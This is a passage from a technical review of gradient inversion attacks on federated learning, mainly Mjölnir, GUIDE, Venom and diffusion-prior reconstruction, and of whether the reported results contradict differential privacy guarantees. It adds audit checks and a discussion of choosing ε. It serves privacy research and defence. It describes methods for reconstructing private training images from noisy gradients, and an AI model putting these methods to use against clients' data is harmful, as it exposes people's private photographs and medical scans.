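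Noise can be much larger than a gradient's entries even when M is small. If a clipped gradient has length 1 and spreads evenly over a million weights, each entry is about 0.001. With M = 0.1, α is 0.99. A photograph with that much noise would look almost clean, but the noise in the gradient would be 100 times larger than the entries. To recover the gradient, the diffusion model would need to have learned a lot about how the entries depend on one another.

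Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Mjölnir is limited by the inversion attack that follows it, and that it has difficulty with transformers, whose gradients are larger and more complex. It also works only against defences that add noise to the gradient.

GUIDE, the method by Carletti and colleagues, instead denoises the image after the inversion. The attacker takes surrogate images that resemble the client's, computes the updates they would produce, and runs an existing attack on those updates. This pairs each flawed reconstruction with its known original. The attacker trains a diffusion model on more than 100,000 such pairs to correct the typical errors of that attack, then applies the model to the reconstruction of the client's image.

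For batches of 256 photographs without a privacy defence, the denoiser raised the PSNR from 12.4 to 14.8 dB and improved the DreamSim score by 27 per cent, although LPIPS got worse. The denoiser helps more when the surrogate pictures are more similar to the client's. It improved DreamSim by 46 per cent on faces from the collection that supplied the surrogate pictures, and by 32 per cent on faces from another collection.

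GUIDE improves the image after the inversion without checking the result against the gradient, so it can sharpen a blurred face into one that no longer fits the gradient. Carletti and colleagues also note that the denoiser has no useful input once noise makes the underlying attack fail, and their tests with noisy gradients support this.

### Learning the inverse in one step

In *Venom*, Hu, Yuan and colleagues replace the search for a matching image with a single calculation followed by a neural network. The attacker takes the noisy gradient of the client's last, fully connected layer and divides a class's weight gradient by its bias gradient, as in the example at the beginning. Here the division gives a list of features that summarises the image.

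Noise makes this division unreliable, especially if the bias gradient is close to zero. Venom therefore scores each class by multiplying the length of its weight gradient by the size of its bias gradient. In the earlier example with three classes, the scores are 0.51, 0.38 and 0.01 before noise, so the attack would rely on the first class. With more classes, it keeps those with unusually high scores and averages their results. This helps while the signal is stronger than the noise, but when the noise dominates, the class that happened to receive the most noise tends to score highest.

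The attack then smooths the list of features. It uses a wavelet transform to separate broad patterns from rapid fluctuations, and treats much of the fluctuation as noise. This makes sense for a photograph, where neighbouring pixels are usually alike, but neighbouring features in a network's last layer don't have to be related, so smoothing may remove signal as well.

Finally, a restoration network turns the features into an image. The attacker trains it by running auxiliary pictures through the client's model, clipping the gradients, adding noise, extracting the features and having the network reconstruct the original pictures from them. The network also adjusts its processing using an estimate of the noise, which is based on how much the smoothing changed the features. It produces the image in one pass rather than over many steps, although Hu and colleagues call it a diffusion network. The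 single pass makes the attack very fast. Once the network was trained, reconstructing a high-resolution photograph took 0.88 seconds on a ResNet, compared with more than nine hours for Mjölnir.

Because the network learns to minimise squared error, its ideal output is the average of all the pictures that fit the features. If the features contained only noise, the best possible network would always return the average auxiliary picture. For centred faces or digits, that average can look a little like many of the targets.

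Venom also requires a model with a fully connected classification layer, and Hu and colleagues report that heavy clipping and coarse rounding of the gradients weaken it.

### What the attacks assume

| Attack | Access to the client's model | Other data | Images per gradient | Knowledge of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Needed to compute gradients of trial images | Diffusion model trained on faces | 1; up to 8 without noise | Not needed |
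| Wang and colleagues (GradInvDiff) | Needed to compute gradients of trial images | Public medical images of the same kind | 1; up to 8 without noise | Not needed |
| Liu and colleagues (Mjölnir) | Gradient shape for denoising, full model for inversion | FashionMNIST | 1 for each training gradient | Optional; sets the starting step |
| Carletti and colleagues (GUIDE) | Full model and training settings, such as the learning rate | Surrogate images similar to the client's | 4 to 256 | Not needed |
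| Hu and colleagues (Venom) | Full model to create training examples, last-layer gradient to attack | Auxiliary images | 1 | ε, δ and C used in training |

Liu and colleagues describe Mjölnir as needing neither the original model's structure nor outside data. This is hard to reconcile with the design, since FashionMNIST is outside data and gradient matching involves running trial images through the client's model. Assuming access to the model is still realistic, because an honest-but-curious server already has it.

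Public images are also easy to find for many tasks. Meng and colleagues stress that their diffusion model doesn't have to match the client's pictures, and they used the one trained on faces to attack other kinds of photographs. But a closer match still helped. On the small convolutional network without noise, the attack reconstructed faces at 41 dB, scenes at 26 dB and varied photographs from ImageNet at 27 dB. With noise, a poor match should matter more, because the prior then supplies more of the picture. None of this data comes from the target's private record, so the post-processing property covers all five attacks.

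The number of images per gradient is a much stronger restriction, and the attack by Meng and colleagues deteriorates quickly as the batch grows. Without noise, its PSNR fell from 41.1 dB for a single face to 24.5 for two, 17.5 for four and 12.1 for eight, which is close to the 11.3 dB for returning the average CelebA face. GUIDE can handle 256 images because the attack it builds on first separates the batch's mixed features into those of individual images.

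Venom uses information about the noise, although Hu and colleagues present it as an attack that needs none. The restoration network estimates the noise from the features alone during the attack, but the attacker first trains it on examples with noise set using ε, δ and C. The formula for combining the classes also contains the noise variance. An attacker who guessed ε, δ or C wrongly would train the network on the wrong amount of noise. But developers often publish these values, and the differential privacy guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows them.

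## Whether the reported attacks on noisy gradients contradict the guarantee

An experiment cannot overturn the proof that denoising leaves the guarantee unchanged, but it can show that the proof's conditions did not hold. If an attack's success rate over many trials exceeds γ, then μ or κ was higher than the analyst assumed, or the attacker knew something about the target that the analyst did not account for.

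To tell whether a reported attack contradicts the guarantee, one needs to know how long a record's gradient could have been, how much noise the client added, and how often the attack would have succeeded without the gradient. The papers that report successful attacks on noisy gradients don't compare the success rate with what the guarantee allows. The values of μ, κ and exact ε below are therefore new calculations, based on the papers' stated settings and a δ of 10⁻⁵.

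### Noise without a clipping norm

Meng and colleagues computed gradients of individual face photographs on their small convolutional network, then added Gaussian noise at four strengths. The last two columns of the table give the guarantee each strength would provide for one release if the client had first clipped the gradient to a length of 1.

| Noise variance | PSNR of the reconstruction | μ if C = 1 | Exact ε if C = 1 |
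|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 28.0 dB | 100 | about 5,400 |
| 0.001 | 24.1 dB | 32 | 634 |
| 0.01 | 15.0 dB | 10 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 dB | 3.2 | 18 |

With the weakest noise, the typical pixel error is about 4 per cent of the brightness range. With the strongest noise, the reconstruction is less accurate than using the average CelebA face as the guess, which scores about 11 dB, depending somewhat on how the photographs are cropped.

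The paper and its appendices give no clipping norm, sensitivity or ε, though the code Meng and colleagues published may contain further settings. As the paper describes the defence, the client adds noise to the whole gradient, whatever its length, so no finite ε holds at any of the four noise strengths. The defence as described therefore gives no differential privacy guarantee for these results to contradict.

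Clipping gradients to a length of 1 would have given only a very weak guarantee. Noise with a variance of 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives an ε of 1 only if the client clips gradients to a length of about 0.027.

The noise also removed most of the attack's lead over earlier attacks. Without noise, it reached 41.1 dB and the best of seven earlier attacks reached 29.4 dB. At a noise variance of 0.01, it reached 15.0 dB, 1.08 dB more than the best earlier attack, which searches the codes of a generative adversarial network, and the two had almost equal LPIPS scores. This lead is uncertain because 15.0 dB is the peak value, found using the true photograph, and Meng and colleagues don't say whether they chose the earlier attacks' images in the same way.

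Meng and colleagues conclude that "simple noise addition is insufficient to ensure gradient privacy", and their results at the two lower variances support this. They describe the noise as a common defence and don't claim to have broken differential privacy.

Huang and colleagues acknowledged in their earlier paper that noise added directly to a gradient can't be related to ε and δ, because the gradient's sensitivity is unknown. In a second test, they scaled each gradient to limit its sensitivity to 1 and set the noise from ε and δ. As expected from the guarantee, the reconstructions got worse as ε fell.

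Huang and colleagues also report better reconstructions when they scaled each gradient to length 1 before adding noise, and they see this as a warning for real systems. If the noise was the same in both tests, the original gradients may have been shorter than 1, in which case scaling lengthened them and the noise hid them less well. The clipping in DP-SGD does not lengthen short gradients.

### Noise meant for an average of many records

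Liu and colleagues tested Mjölnir on noise that they did set from ε and δ. In their formula, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of

(2C/m) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where m is the number of records in the smallest client's dataset. This is the older formula for Gaussian noise, with a sensitivity of 2C/m. They use it for values of ε up to 10, at which it gives only slightly too little noise.

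The sensitivity makes a much bigger difference. Suppose a client clips each of 1,000 images' gradients to length C and sends their average. Replacing one image changes the average by up to 2C/1,000, so the formula gives enough noise with m = 1,000. But if the client sends the gradient of a single image, replacing that image can change the release by up to 2C, and the formula with m = 1,000 gives a thousandth of the noise needed.

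The paper gives no values for C or m. It describes clipping the client's gradient as a whole, but a sensitivity of 2C/m requires clipping each record's gradient before averaging. Mjölnir's denoiser learns from single-image gradients and the attack reconstructs single images, which suggests that the attacked gradients also came from single images.

The class labels provide a simple test of whether the stated ε held for each image, because the attacks recover the label along with the image. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess is right with probability κ = 0.1. An ε of 1 limits any attacker to a success rate of e¹ · 0.1 + 10⁻⁵, or about 27 per cent. The table compares this limit with the label accuracies that Liu and colleagues report at ε = 1. DLG is the gradient matching attack by Zhu and colleagues, and GRNN is an earlier attack that uses a generative network.

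| Private images | Classes | Limit at ε = 1 | DLG | Mjölnir | GRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 27% | 68% | 85% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.7% | 77% | 88% | 100% |
| STL10 | 10 | 27% | 78% | 81% | 100% |

All nine accuracies are far above the limit, and those on CIFAR-100 are at least 28 times as high. Unless nearly all the test images came from a few classes, the noise did not give each image an ε of 1. The results from plain gradient matching, which uses no denoiser, are enough to show this.

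The image results also suggest weak noise. On MNIST, Mjölnir's PSNR rose from 17.9 dB at ε = 1 to 33.1 dB at ε = 10, and was 3 to 13 dB higher than GRNN's. On CIFAR-100, both methods reached 18.2 dB at ε = 1, but at ε = 5 GRNN reached 20.6 dB and Mjölnir 19.0 dB. GRNN does not denoise the gradient first, so Mjölnir's diffusion model brought little or no benefit on these photographs.

The cosine similarity between noisy and clean gradients is a further clue, although the paper's versions differ on what the numbers measure. In the first version, Liu and colleagues list a similarity of 0.992 for the noisy MNIST gradients at ε = 2, and 0.979 for CIFAR-100. In a later version, they give the same numbers for the output of NBNet, an image denoiser.

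Suppose the label in the first version is correct. Random noise in many dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient, so if the noise is r times as long as the gradient, their sum has a cosine similarity of about

1/√(1 + r²)

with the clean gradient. A similarity of 0.992 means that r is about 0.13, so the noise was only 13 per cent as long as the gradient. For CIFAR-100 the figure is 21 per cent. Mjölnir raised the similarities to 0.996 and 0.990, which corresponds to removing about half of the squared error.

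Correctly calibrated noise would have been far longer than the gradient. For a network with 10,000 weights, a single-image gradient of length C and a sensitivity of C, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.42C per coordinate at ε = 2. The noise vector is then about 242 times as long as the gradient, and the similarity is about 0.004. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.01, positive or negative, so nobody could detect the gradient from the similarity. With a sensitivity of 2C, the noise would be twice as long and the similarity about 0.002.

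For the same network, noise of 13 per cent fits the formula if m is at least about 3,800. That would be a reasonable size for a client's dataset, but μ for a single image would then be about 785, and the exact ε would be more than 300,000 instead of 2.

If the label in the later version is correct, the similarity of the noisy gradients is unknown, but the similarity of the denoised gradients is still hard to reconcile with an ε of 2 for each image. If the noise were correctly calibrated, a denoiser could do little more than return a typical gradient. A typical gradient would reach a similarity of 0.99 only if different images had nearly identical gradients, and then the attacks could not have recovered the images' labels so reliably.

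The noise would have been right if each release had been an average of individually clipped gradients from m records. But then the attacks would have had to recover one image from the averaged gradients of thousands, and the guarantee would have ruled out label accuracies like those in the table.

Liu and colleagues also tested Laplace noise, using the same 2C/m divided by ε. The usual guarantee for Laplace noise depends on the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, which can be 100 times larger than the length of the change for a network with 10,000 weights. If C limits the ordinary length of the gradient, this noise is too weak for that guarantee, even for an average of m records.

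In the published abstract, Liu and colleagues describe Mjölnir as the first attempt "to break the shield of gradient perturbation protection". They recommend that defenders use cryptography or other methods that don't rely on noise, though they acknowledge that cryptography takes more computation and storage. Their results are a warning that a formula copied from one setting can leave images exposed in another, but they don't show that noise fails when it is scaled to the sensitivity of the release.

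### Success rates that require a very good guess

Hu and colleagues state more of their settings, which allows a closer check of Venom. They use C = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε values of 1, 5 and 10. Their algorithm for creating training examples clips the weight gradient and the bias gradient of the last layer separately, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.84C/ε. Each part can have length C, so together they can have length √2 · C, and

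μ = √2 · ε / 4.84 ≈ 0.29ε.

Clipping the two parts separately weakens the guarantee only slightly. When the stated ε is 1, the exact ε is about 1.1.

The noise should be much larger than the gradient's individual entries. With 512 features and ten classes, the last layer has 5,120 weights. If the weight gradient has length 1, a typical entry is about 0.014, and the noise at ε = 1 is about 350 times larger.

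Hu and colleagues count a reconstruction as a success if its SSIM is above 0.5, and average the results over 50 images per dataset. Rearranging the formula for γ gives the lowest prior-only success rate at which a reported success rate is possible:

κ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(success rate) − μ).

Each cell of the table gives the success rate that Hu and colleagues report for Venom, followed by the κ it requires.

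| Private images | ε = 1 (μ = 0.29) | ε = 5 (μ = 1.46) | ε = 10 (μ = 2.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90%, needs 84% | 97%, needs 66% | 99%, needs 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72%, needs 61% | 86%, needs 35% | 88%, needs 4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65%, needs 54% | 78%, needs 25% | 88%, needs 4% |
| ImageNet | 10%, needs 6% | 28%, needs 2% | 45%, needs 0.1% |

For the reported attacks to be consistent with the guarantee at ε = 1, someone who had never seen the gradient would need to reconstruct 84 per cent of the MNIST digits and 61 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs well enough to pass the SSIM threshold. The paper doesn't report results for the image prior alone, so it's unclear whether this is possible.

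A high κ is most plausible for MNIST, because every digit has a black border and the SSIM formula gives a perfect score of 1 where both images are completely black. A guess with a black border and a vague digit in the middle therefore starts with an advantage. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such common background. Their pixel values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the brightness range, so always returning the average picture gives a PSNR of about 12 dB. Venom averaged 21.8 dB at ε = 1, with an average SSIM of 0.805. A guess made without the gradient seems unlikely to do that well.

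Hu and colleagues also say that Venom's performance falls significantly when ε is below 0.5, which counts against a high κ. If an attacker could succeed on 84 per cent of MNIST digits without the gradient, then no amount of noise should lower Venom's success rate from 90 per cent to below 84, provided that the attacker retrained the network for the stronger noise. Hu and colleagues give no figures for ε below 0.5, so the size of the drop is unknown.

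Chance explains only a small part of the results. With 50 images, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 79 to 96 per cent for the 90 per cent success rate on MNIST, and 58 to 83 per cent for the 72 per cent rate on CIFAR-10. Even at the lower ends of these intervals, κ would have to be 69 per cent on MNIST and 47 per cent on CIFAR-10.

Weaker noise than the algorithm specifies would explain the results more easily. When describing earlier work, Hu and colleagues say that the noise depends on a sensitivity of 2C/m, as in Mjölnir, although their own algorithm uses C. If the experiments used 2C/m, even an m of 20 would raise μ from 0.29 to 2.92 at ε = 1. The required κ would then fall from 84 to 5 per cent on MNIST and from 61 to 1 per cent on CIFAR-10. With an m in the hundreds, the guarantee would no longer usefully limit the attack. But Hu and colleagues don't say that the experiments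 used this sensitivity.

The clipping may also have differed from what the calculation assumes. The algorithm calls a "clip" function without defining it. If that function caps each entry at 1 instead of capping the length of the whole gradient, it would leave most gradients unchanged, and their lengths could be much greater than √2.

The training data could be another source of information. Venom's restoration network learns from auxiliary images, and Hu and colleagues don't say how they kept these apart from the test images. But even if the network had memorised all 50 test images, it would still have to choose the right one, and with κ = 1/50 and μ = 0.29, it could do so at most 4 per cent of the time. To succeed more often, it would need test images that closely resembled one another, or to have trained on the same noisy gradients that it later attacked. In the second case, it could have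 memorised which image belonged to which noise pattern, and the noise would offer no protection.

The results are compatible with the stated noise only if prior-only success was very high. Otherwise, something in the experiment differed from its description. The published settings don't show which explanation is correct.

The comparison between Venom and Mjölnir has a related problem. For MNIST and CIFAR-100, the PSNRs that Hu and colleagues list for Mjölnir match those Liu and colleagues published to two decimal places at all three values of ε. The figures for GRNN don't match, and at ε = 1 its PSNR on MNIST is 14.7 dB in the Mjölnir paper but 6.4 dB in the Venom paper. If Hu and colleagues copied the Mjölnir figures and ran GRNN themselves, the two attacks may have faced different amounts of noise or different networks. Hu and colleagues say, however, that all their experiments used identical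 privacy settings.

Hu and colleagues conclude that their results "challenge prevailing assumptions about DP robustness" and call for stronger defences. They list conditions that weaken Venom, and consider an ε below 0.5 rare in practice because it makes models much less useful. One defence they suggest is adding correlated noise to the weight and bias gradients, to disrupt the division that Venom relies on. A developer who did this would have to recalculate μ, because correlated noise can be weaker in some directions than in others.

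### What to check when an attack seems to break the guarantee

All the information that these papers leave out is cheap to collect during an experiment. Five checks would show whether an attack exceeds the limit:

1. **Check the clipping.** Report C and confirm that no clipped gradient is longer than C. If the client clips k parts of the gradient separately, each to length C, the whole gradient can have length √k · C.

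2. **Calculate the sensitivity of what the attacker receives.** For the gradient of one image, it is C if the image can be added or removed and 2C if it can be replaced. Dividing by m is correct only if the client averages m clipped gradients and releases nothing but the noisy average.

3. **Calculate μ from the noise that the code actually adds.** The noise vector should be about σC√n long for a network with n weights. For 10,000 weights and σ = 4.84, that is 484 times the clipping norm. If the noisy gradient still looks much like the clean one, the noise is too weak. When the attacker sees several rounds, μ must cover all of them.

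4. **Run the attack on noise alone.** Give the attack releases that contain the same noise but no gradient from the target, then count how often the output happens to match the target. The proof of the success bound also works with this rate in place of κ. Suppose the attack matches 20 per cent of the targets from noise alone. With μ = 0.29, it can match at most 29 per cent from the real releases, apart from sampling error, so a rate of 90 per cent would be clear evidence of a fault. The test needs enough images to tell the two rates apart.

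5. **Keep the test data separate.** The attacker must not use the target images or their noisy gradients to train the denoiser, adjust its settings or decide when to stop.

If an attack still exceeds the limit after these checks, the next places to look are the code that generates the noise and the calculation of μ.

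## What an attacker with a strong image prior can still do

An attacker can produce the right photograph without violating the guarantee, because the limit on their success depends on what they knew beforehand. A better image prior raises κ, the chance of success without the release, but doesn't change μ.

If the attacker has narrowed the target down to two equally likely photographs, then κ = 0.5, and the limit γ in the running example is 0.58 after one round and 0.98 after 100. The attacker needs no diffusion model, because they already have both pictures in full detail. They only need enough information from the release to favor one over the other.

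This limit applies to the pair that is easiest to tell apart, whose gradients have length C and point in opposite directions. For two gradients of length C with a cosine similarity of c, the best guess is right with probability

Φ(μ · √((1 − c)/2)).

After 100 rounds, this is 93 per cent if the gradients are at right angles and 63 per cent if c is 0.95. Two nearly identical pictures of the same person may therefore be hard to tell apart, but an attacker who confuses them still learns what the person looks like.

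### The same attacker without the record

*Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on choosing ε, notes that differential privacy makes no assumptions about what the attacker knows. Differential privacy therefore can't guarantee that an attacker will guess wrong. It only limits how much one record can change the result.

For images, this means comparing two runs of the same attack, one in which the client trained on a photograph of a woman called Alice and one in which it trained without that photograph. The attacker has the same diffusion model and background knowledge in both. If Alice's portrait is on her employer's website, the attacker can submit it as the reconstruction in both runs, and it may closely resemble the private photograph. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the attacker's result is the same whether or not the client trained on her photograph.

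Knowledge about a population works the same way. Suppose 70 per cent of a clinic's patients have an enlarged heart, and the attacker knows this from a published study. A reconstructed X-ray that shows an enlarged heart will be right for 70 per cent of patients, including those whose scans the clinic never used for training. One round of the running example can raise this success rate to at most 77 per cent. If the attacker instead learned the population figure from the trained model, leaving out one patient's scan would hardly have changed that figure.

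### A diffusion prior against DP-SGD

In *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024), Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues measured how much a realistic image prior helps an attacker. They assumed a malicious server that can replace the client's model with a single linear layer without a bias and use the layer's output as the loss. The gradient is then the image itself. After the client clips the gradient and adds noise, the server receives a dimmed, noisy copy of the image.

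The server first restores the picture's brightness, which amplifies the noise by the same factor. It doesn't know this factor but can find it by trying several values. It then feeds the picture into a diffusion model at the step whose noise level matches the picture's and runs the remaining denoising steps without adding new noise.

One CIFAR-10 photograph in the paper has a length of 27.24, so clipping it to C = 1 dims it about 27-fold. With σ = 1/30, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.033. When the server restores the brightness, this rises to 0.91, nearly the full range from black to white. Schwethelm and colleagues report that diffusion models can extract information from such pictures that people can't see.

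The experiments targeted 5,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ (faces) and ImageNet (varied photographs). The diffusion attack had less error than an attack that returned the noisy image unchanged, but more than an attacker with a shortlist of 256 images that included the target.

The paper reports its results as a function of C/σ, which equals μ for a single gradient when C = 1, as in its worked example. The table adds the exact ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ and the limit on leaked bits, both calculated from μ.

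| μ | Exact ε | Bits leaked, at most | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 284 | 289 | Start to differ from the original but share features such as its class, colours or the person's gender |
| 5 | 33 | 18 | On average no more similar to the original than another test image is |

In the running example, μ reaches 5.06 after 600 rounds. The manipulated layer's gradient is the same image in every round, so the server could average the 600 releases and get a picture about as noisy as the bottom row. This diffusion attack would then recover almost nothing distinctive. But for an attacker with a shortlist of 256 photographs, the limit at μ = 5 is 99 per cent, although photographs with similar gradients would be harder to tell apart. So a failed reconstruction doesn't show that the release contains too little information to identify the target.

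Schwethelm and colleagues say that a μ of 5 or less indicates good privacy protection, but this describes how well the noise stops their attack, not how well it hides who took part.

They also conclude that existing limits on reconstruction don't model image priors well. The limit they tested assumes the shortlist of 256, which fixes κ at about 0.4 per cent. The formula for γ works for any κ, as Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge, but there is no reliable way to calculate κ for all the information about images that a diffusion model has learned.

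### When the prior doesn't fit the target

The same group then used diffusion models trained on different datasets from the target images. A model trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. A model trained on ImageNet reconstructed faces and greyscale chest X-rays.

The worse the match, the less noise it took to make the reconstructions useless. With heavy noise, they resembled the diffusion model's training data more than the target. Even badly matched models produced reasonable reconstructions when the noise was light, as expected from Bayes' rule.

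Schwethelm and colleagues note that diffusion models are widely available for many kinds of images, so a developer shouldn't count on the attacker's prior being a poor match for the training images. Hiding the noise level doesn't help much either, since the attack did only slightly worse when they estimated the noise from the picture itself. Knowledge of specific kinds of images mattered much more, because two traditional denoisers that use only general image patterns did far worse at every noise level.

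The attacker in these experiments has unusual power because it can replace the model with one linear layer, which many clients could notice or block. An honest-but-curious server would have a harder task. But the thresholds of 5 and 20 come from particular diffusion models and could fall as attackers find better ones, although the limits calculated from μ would stay the same.

### Recovered, invented or inferred

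Suppose a reconstructed face wears glasses and so does the person in the private photograph. The picture looks the same whether the release contained evidence of the glasses, the diffusion model added them and they matched by chance, or the attacker knew that the photographs come from a group in which most people wear glasses.

Schwethelm and colleagues propose a way to check reconstructions without the original. The attacker runs a diffusion model with random sampling several times on the same noisy picture and looks for features that stay the same across runs. In tests with five reconstructions per picture, their average similarity to one another was a good estimate of their similarity to the original. For one face, the hair colour stayed the same down to a μ of 20, and the gender was recognisable down to a μ of 5.

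Reconstructions can also agree on a feature because it is common in the prior. If 90 per cent of the faces that a diffusion model generates have no glasses, five faces generated from pure noise will all lack glasses 59 per cent of the time. Running the attack on noise alone, one of the five checks listed earlier, shows whether the agreement came from the target's record.

| Source of a correct feature | Several reconstructions from one release | Attack on releases without the target |
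|---|---|---|
| Recovered from the release | Usually agree | Matches the target less often |
| Invented by the diffusion model | Often disagree | Matches just as often, by luck |
| Inferred from the group | Usually agree | Matches about as often |

Only the first row is leakage that differential privacy limits. A feature can also have more than one source. For example, an attacker might be 70 per cent sure of it before seeing the release and 90 per cent sure afterwards. Invented features can still harm someone if other people believe them, but adding noise to the gradient wouldn't prevent that.

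### How the measure of success changes κ

The same release can protect one fact about a photograph and reveal another. The table applies three definitions of attack success to the running example.

| What the attacker must get right | κ | γ after 1 round | γ after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph, out of 1,000 equally likely ones | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| Hair colour, if 40 per cent of people have the most common one | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
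| Whether the person wears glasses, if 90 per cent don't | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.9996 |

All these limits hold at once. The attacker usually can't identify the photograph (top row), but 100 rounds may be enough to reveal the person's hair colour. A developer who reported only the top row would omit this second risk.

When success means getting within a distance η of the target, κ depends on both η and the prior. Suppose plausible images vary in only 20 independent directions, and the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1. The best guess is the centre, so κ = η²⁰. If η is 0.5, κ is about one in a million and γ after 100 rounds is 0.35 per cent. If η is 0.8, κ is 1.2 per cent and γ is 42 per cent.

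If the developer ignores this structure and lets all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image vary independently, κ appears to be about 10⁻²⁹⁸ at η = 0.8. After 600 rounds, the formula gives a γ of about 10⁻²²², whereas the limit for an attacker who knows the 20 directions is 99.7 per cent. The formula is correct in both cases, but the smaller figure applies to an attacker who knows almost nothing about images.

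Balle and colleagues point out that the best attack with a wrong prior can't do better than the best attack with the correct one. Developers should therefore calculate κ from the distribution the targets really come from, even if no attacker knows it exactly.

An attack's measured success also depends on which images the developer compares with the reconstruction. For an attacker who knows only the distribution of the records, Cummings and colleagues score the guess against either a randomly chosen training record or the most similar one. These scores can differ greatly for image generators. If a generated face has a 0.1 per cent chance of resembling any one training photograph, it has a 63 per cent chance of resembling at least one of 1,000 independent photographs. An attack can therefore appear to recover someone's face without using any gradient.

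### Whether a very large ε is enough

Researchers disagree about how much noise a client needs, partly because they disagree about which attackers to plan for. The case for less noise is strongest where participation isn't secret. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a social network whose membership is public but whose members share private photographs. Such a network could accept a large ε if that ε still prevents the reconstruction of photographs. Ertan and van Dijk also say that standard analyses give the attacker knowledge that isn't realistically available.

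Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) take this argument furthest in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*. They trained models to classify skin lesions and to outline livers and liver tumours in CT scans. The table shows the models' scores, where 100 is perfect, and the highest possible success rate of a worst-case attacker, who only has to match a gradient to an image in the training database.

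| ε | Skin lesion score | Worst-case limit | Liver tumour score | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6 | 0.03% | 1.0 | 1.7% |
| 8 | 37.5 | 1.2% | 3.0 | 18% |
| 20 | 42.8 | 22% | 5.6 | 74% |
| 10⁹ | 52.0 | 100% | 29.7 | 100% |
| No privacy | 51.7 | 100% | 28.4 | 100% |

They also tested an attack they call realistic. It reconstructed every image when there was no noise, but it reconstructed no images at any of the listed values of ε, including a billion. They conclude that "not using DP at all is negligent" when training on sensitive data, since DP with even a very large ε stopped this attack and barely reduced the model's performance.

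The result in the 2023 preprint *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* is a good argument for adding some noise rather than none, but it provides little evidence about attackers with diffusion models. The preprint's realistic attacker may know the size of the images but nothing about their contents. A reconstruction also had to reach an SSIM above 0.8 to count as a success, so one that revealed the diagnosis but not the fine detail could count as a failure.

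For the skin lesion attack at an ε of a billion, Ziller and colleagues list a σ of 0.02. A single gradient with that noise has a μ of 50, well above the 20 at which Schwethelm and colleagues' reconstructions started to lose detail. The noise in each pixel can still be large. If the gradient is the image itself, a 256 by 256 colour photograph of medium brightness has a length of about 220, so after the server restores the brightness, the noise in each pixel is about 4.4 times the full brightness range. An attacker without a prior sees static, but a diffusion model can combine weak evidence from nearly 200,000 pixel values. Schwethelm and colleagues didn't test skin lesions, so it's uncertain how well their attack would work on them. Ziller and Kaissis worked on both papers, and the later one found that image priors greatly increase what an attacker can reconstruct.

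Very large values of ε are most tempting when there is little training data, as with the liver collection, which has only 131 scans. On RadImageNet, which has more than 1.3 million medical images, an ε of 8 gave a score of 68.8, compared with 71.8 without privacy, and the worst-case limit was 0.04 per cent.

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, show how strongly the acceptable ε depends on the prior. If δ is 0, a release can multiply the odds of a correct guess by at most e^ε. The success rate is therefore at most

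e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ).

With two equally likely candidates and an ε of 1, this is 73 per cent. Swanberg and colleagues extend the result to positive δ and to attacks on several people at once. They then ask which ε would keep the release from turning more than 5 per cent of an attacker's failures into successes. Their examples are secrets in a language model's training text, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and a guarantee that covers replacing a record. The κ values below for passwords and names follow from their results and the formula.

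| Secret | κ for the easiest one to guess | Largest acceptable ε |
|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 10⁻⁹ | 17.8 |
| Name in an email | About 0.005 | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password chosen by a person | About 0.19 | 0.25 |

The random number and the password have the same billion possible values. The password needs a much smaller ε because many people choose the same passwords, such as 123456789. For the names, a language model estimated how well each candidate fitted the surrounding text, much as a diffusion model can estimate which faces are plausible.

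Swanberg and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on 100 artificial secrets with ten possible values each. At an ε of 10, their attack on the finished model did much worse than the best possible attack on the noisy data in a simplified version of the problem. The best attack almost reached their limit when all values were equally likely, but fell short of it for passwords and names. Their limit may therefore be too cautious for uneven priors, though it is much closer to the best attack than the experiment on the finished model suggests.

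They warn developers not to use such calculations as a blanket reason to weaken privacy, and leave open what happens when the attacker knows the prior only approximately. In *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) similarly note that a more precise analysis can lower the calculated ε by orders of magnitude without changing how much the system leaks.

Protecting only against reconstruction also leaves people exposed if taking part is itself sensitive. For example, if everyone in a training set has the same disease, revealing that a patient took part can reveal their diagnosis. Ziller and colleagues nevertheless consider attacks that reveal participation to be of very low practical relevance in medicine. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) studied such attacks on medical models and found that average success rates can severely underestimate the risk to individual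 patients. Underrepresented groups, such as patients with rare diseases, were at disproportionately high risk, and the number of highly exposed patients grew with model size. Whether reconstruction attacks show the same pattern is an open question.

Cummings and colleagues suggest choosing ε by first describing the attackers a particular release might face. Their example is a dataset of about 166,000 births that Israel's health ministry published in 2024 with an ε of 9.98. The designers had capped ε at 10 partly because earlier releases of very different data used similar values. Cummings and colleagues instead consider a health organisation with complete records for its own members, a baby shop that can infer birth dates from purchases, and a curious neighbour with no records. Each starts with a different κ. For photographs, the corresponding attackers might be a hospital with other scans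 of the same patient, a company with a large collection of faces, and a stranger with a public diffusion model.

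## Which updates, people and rounds the guarantee covers

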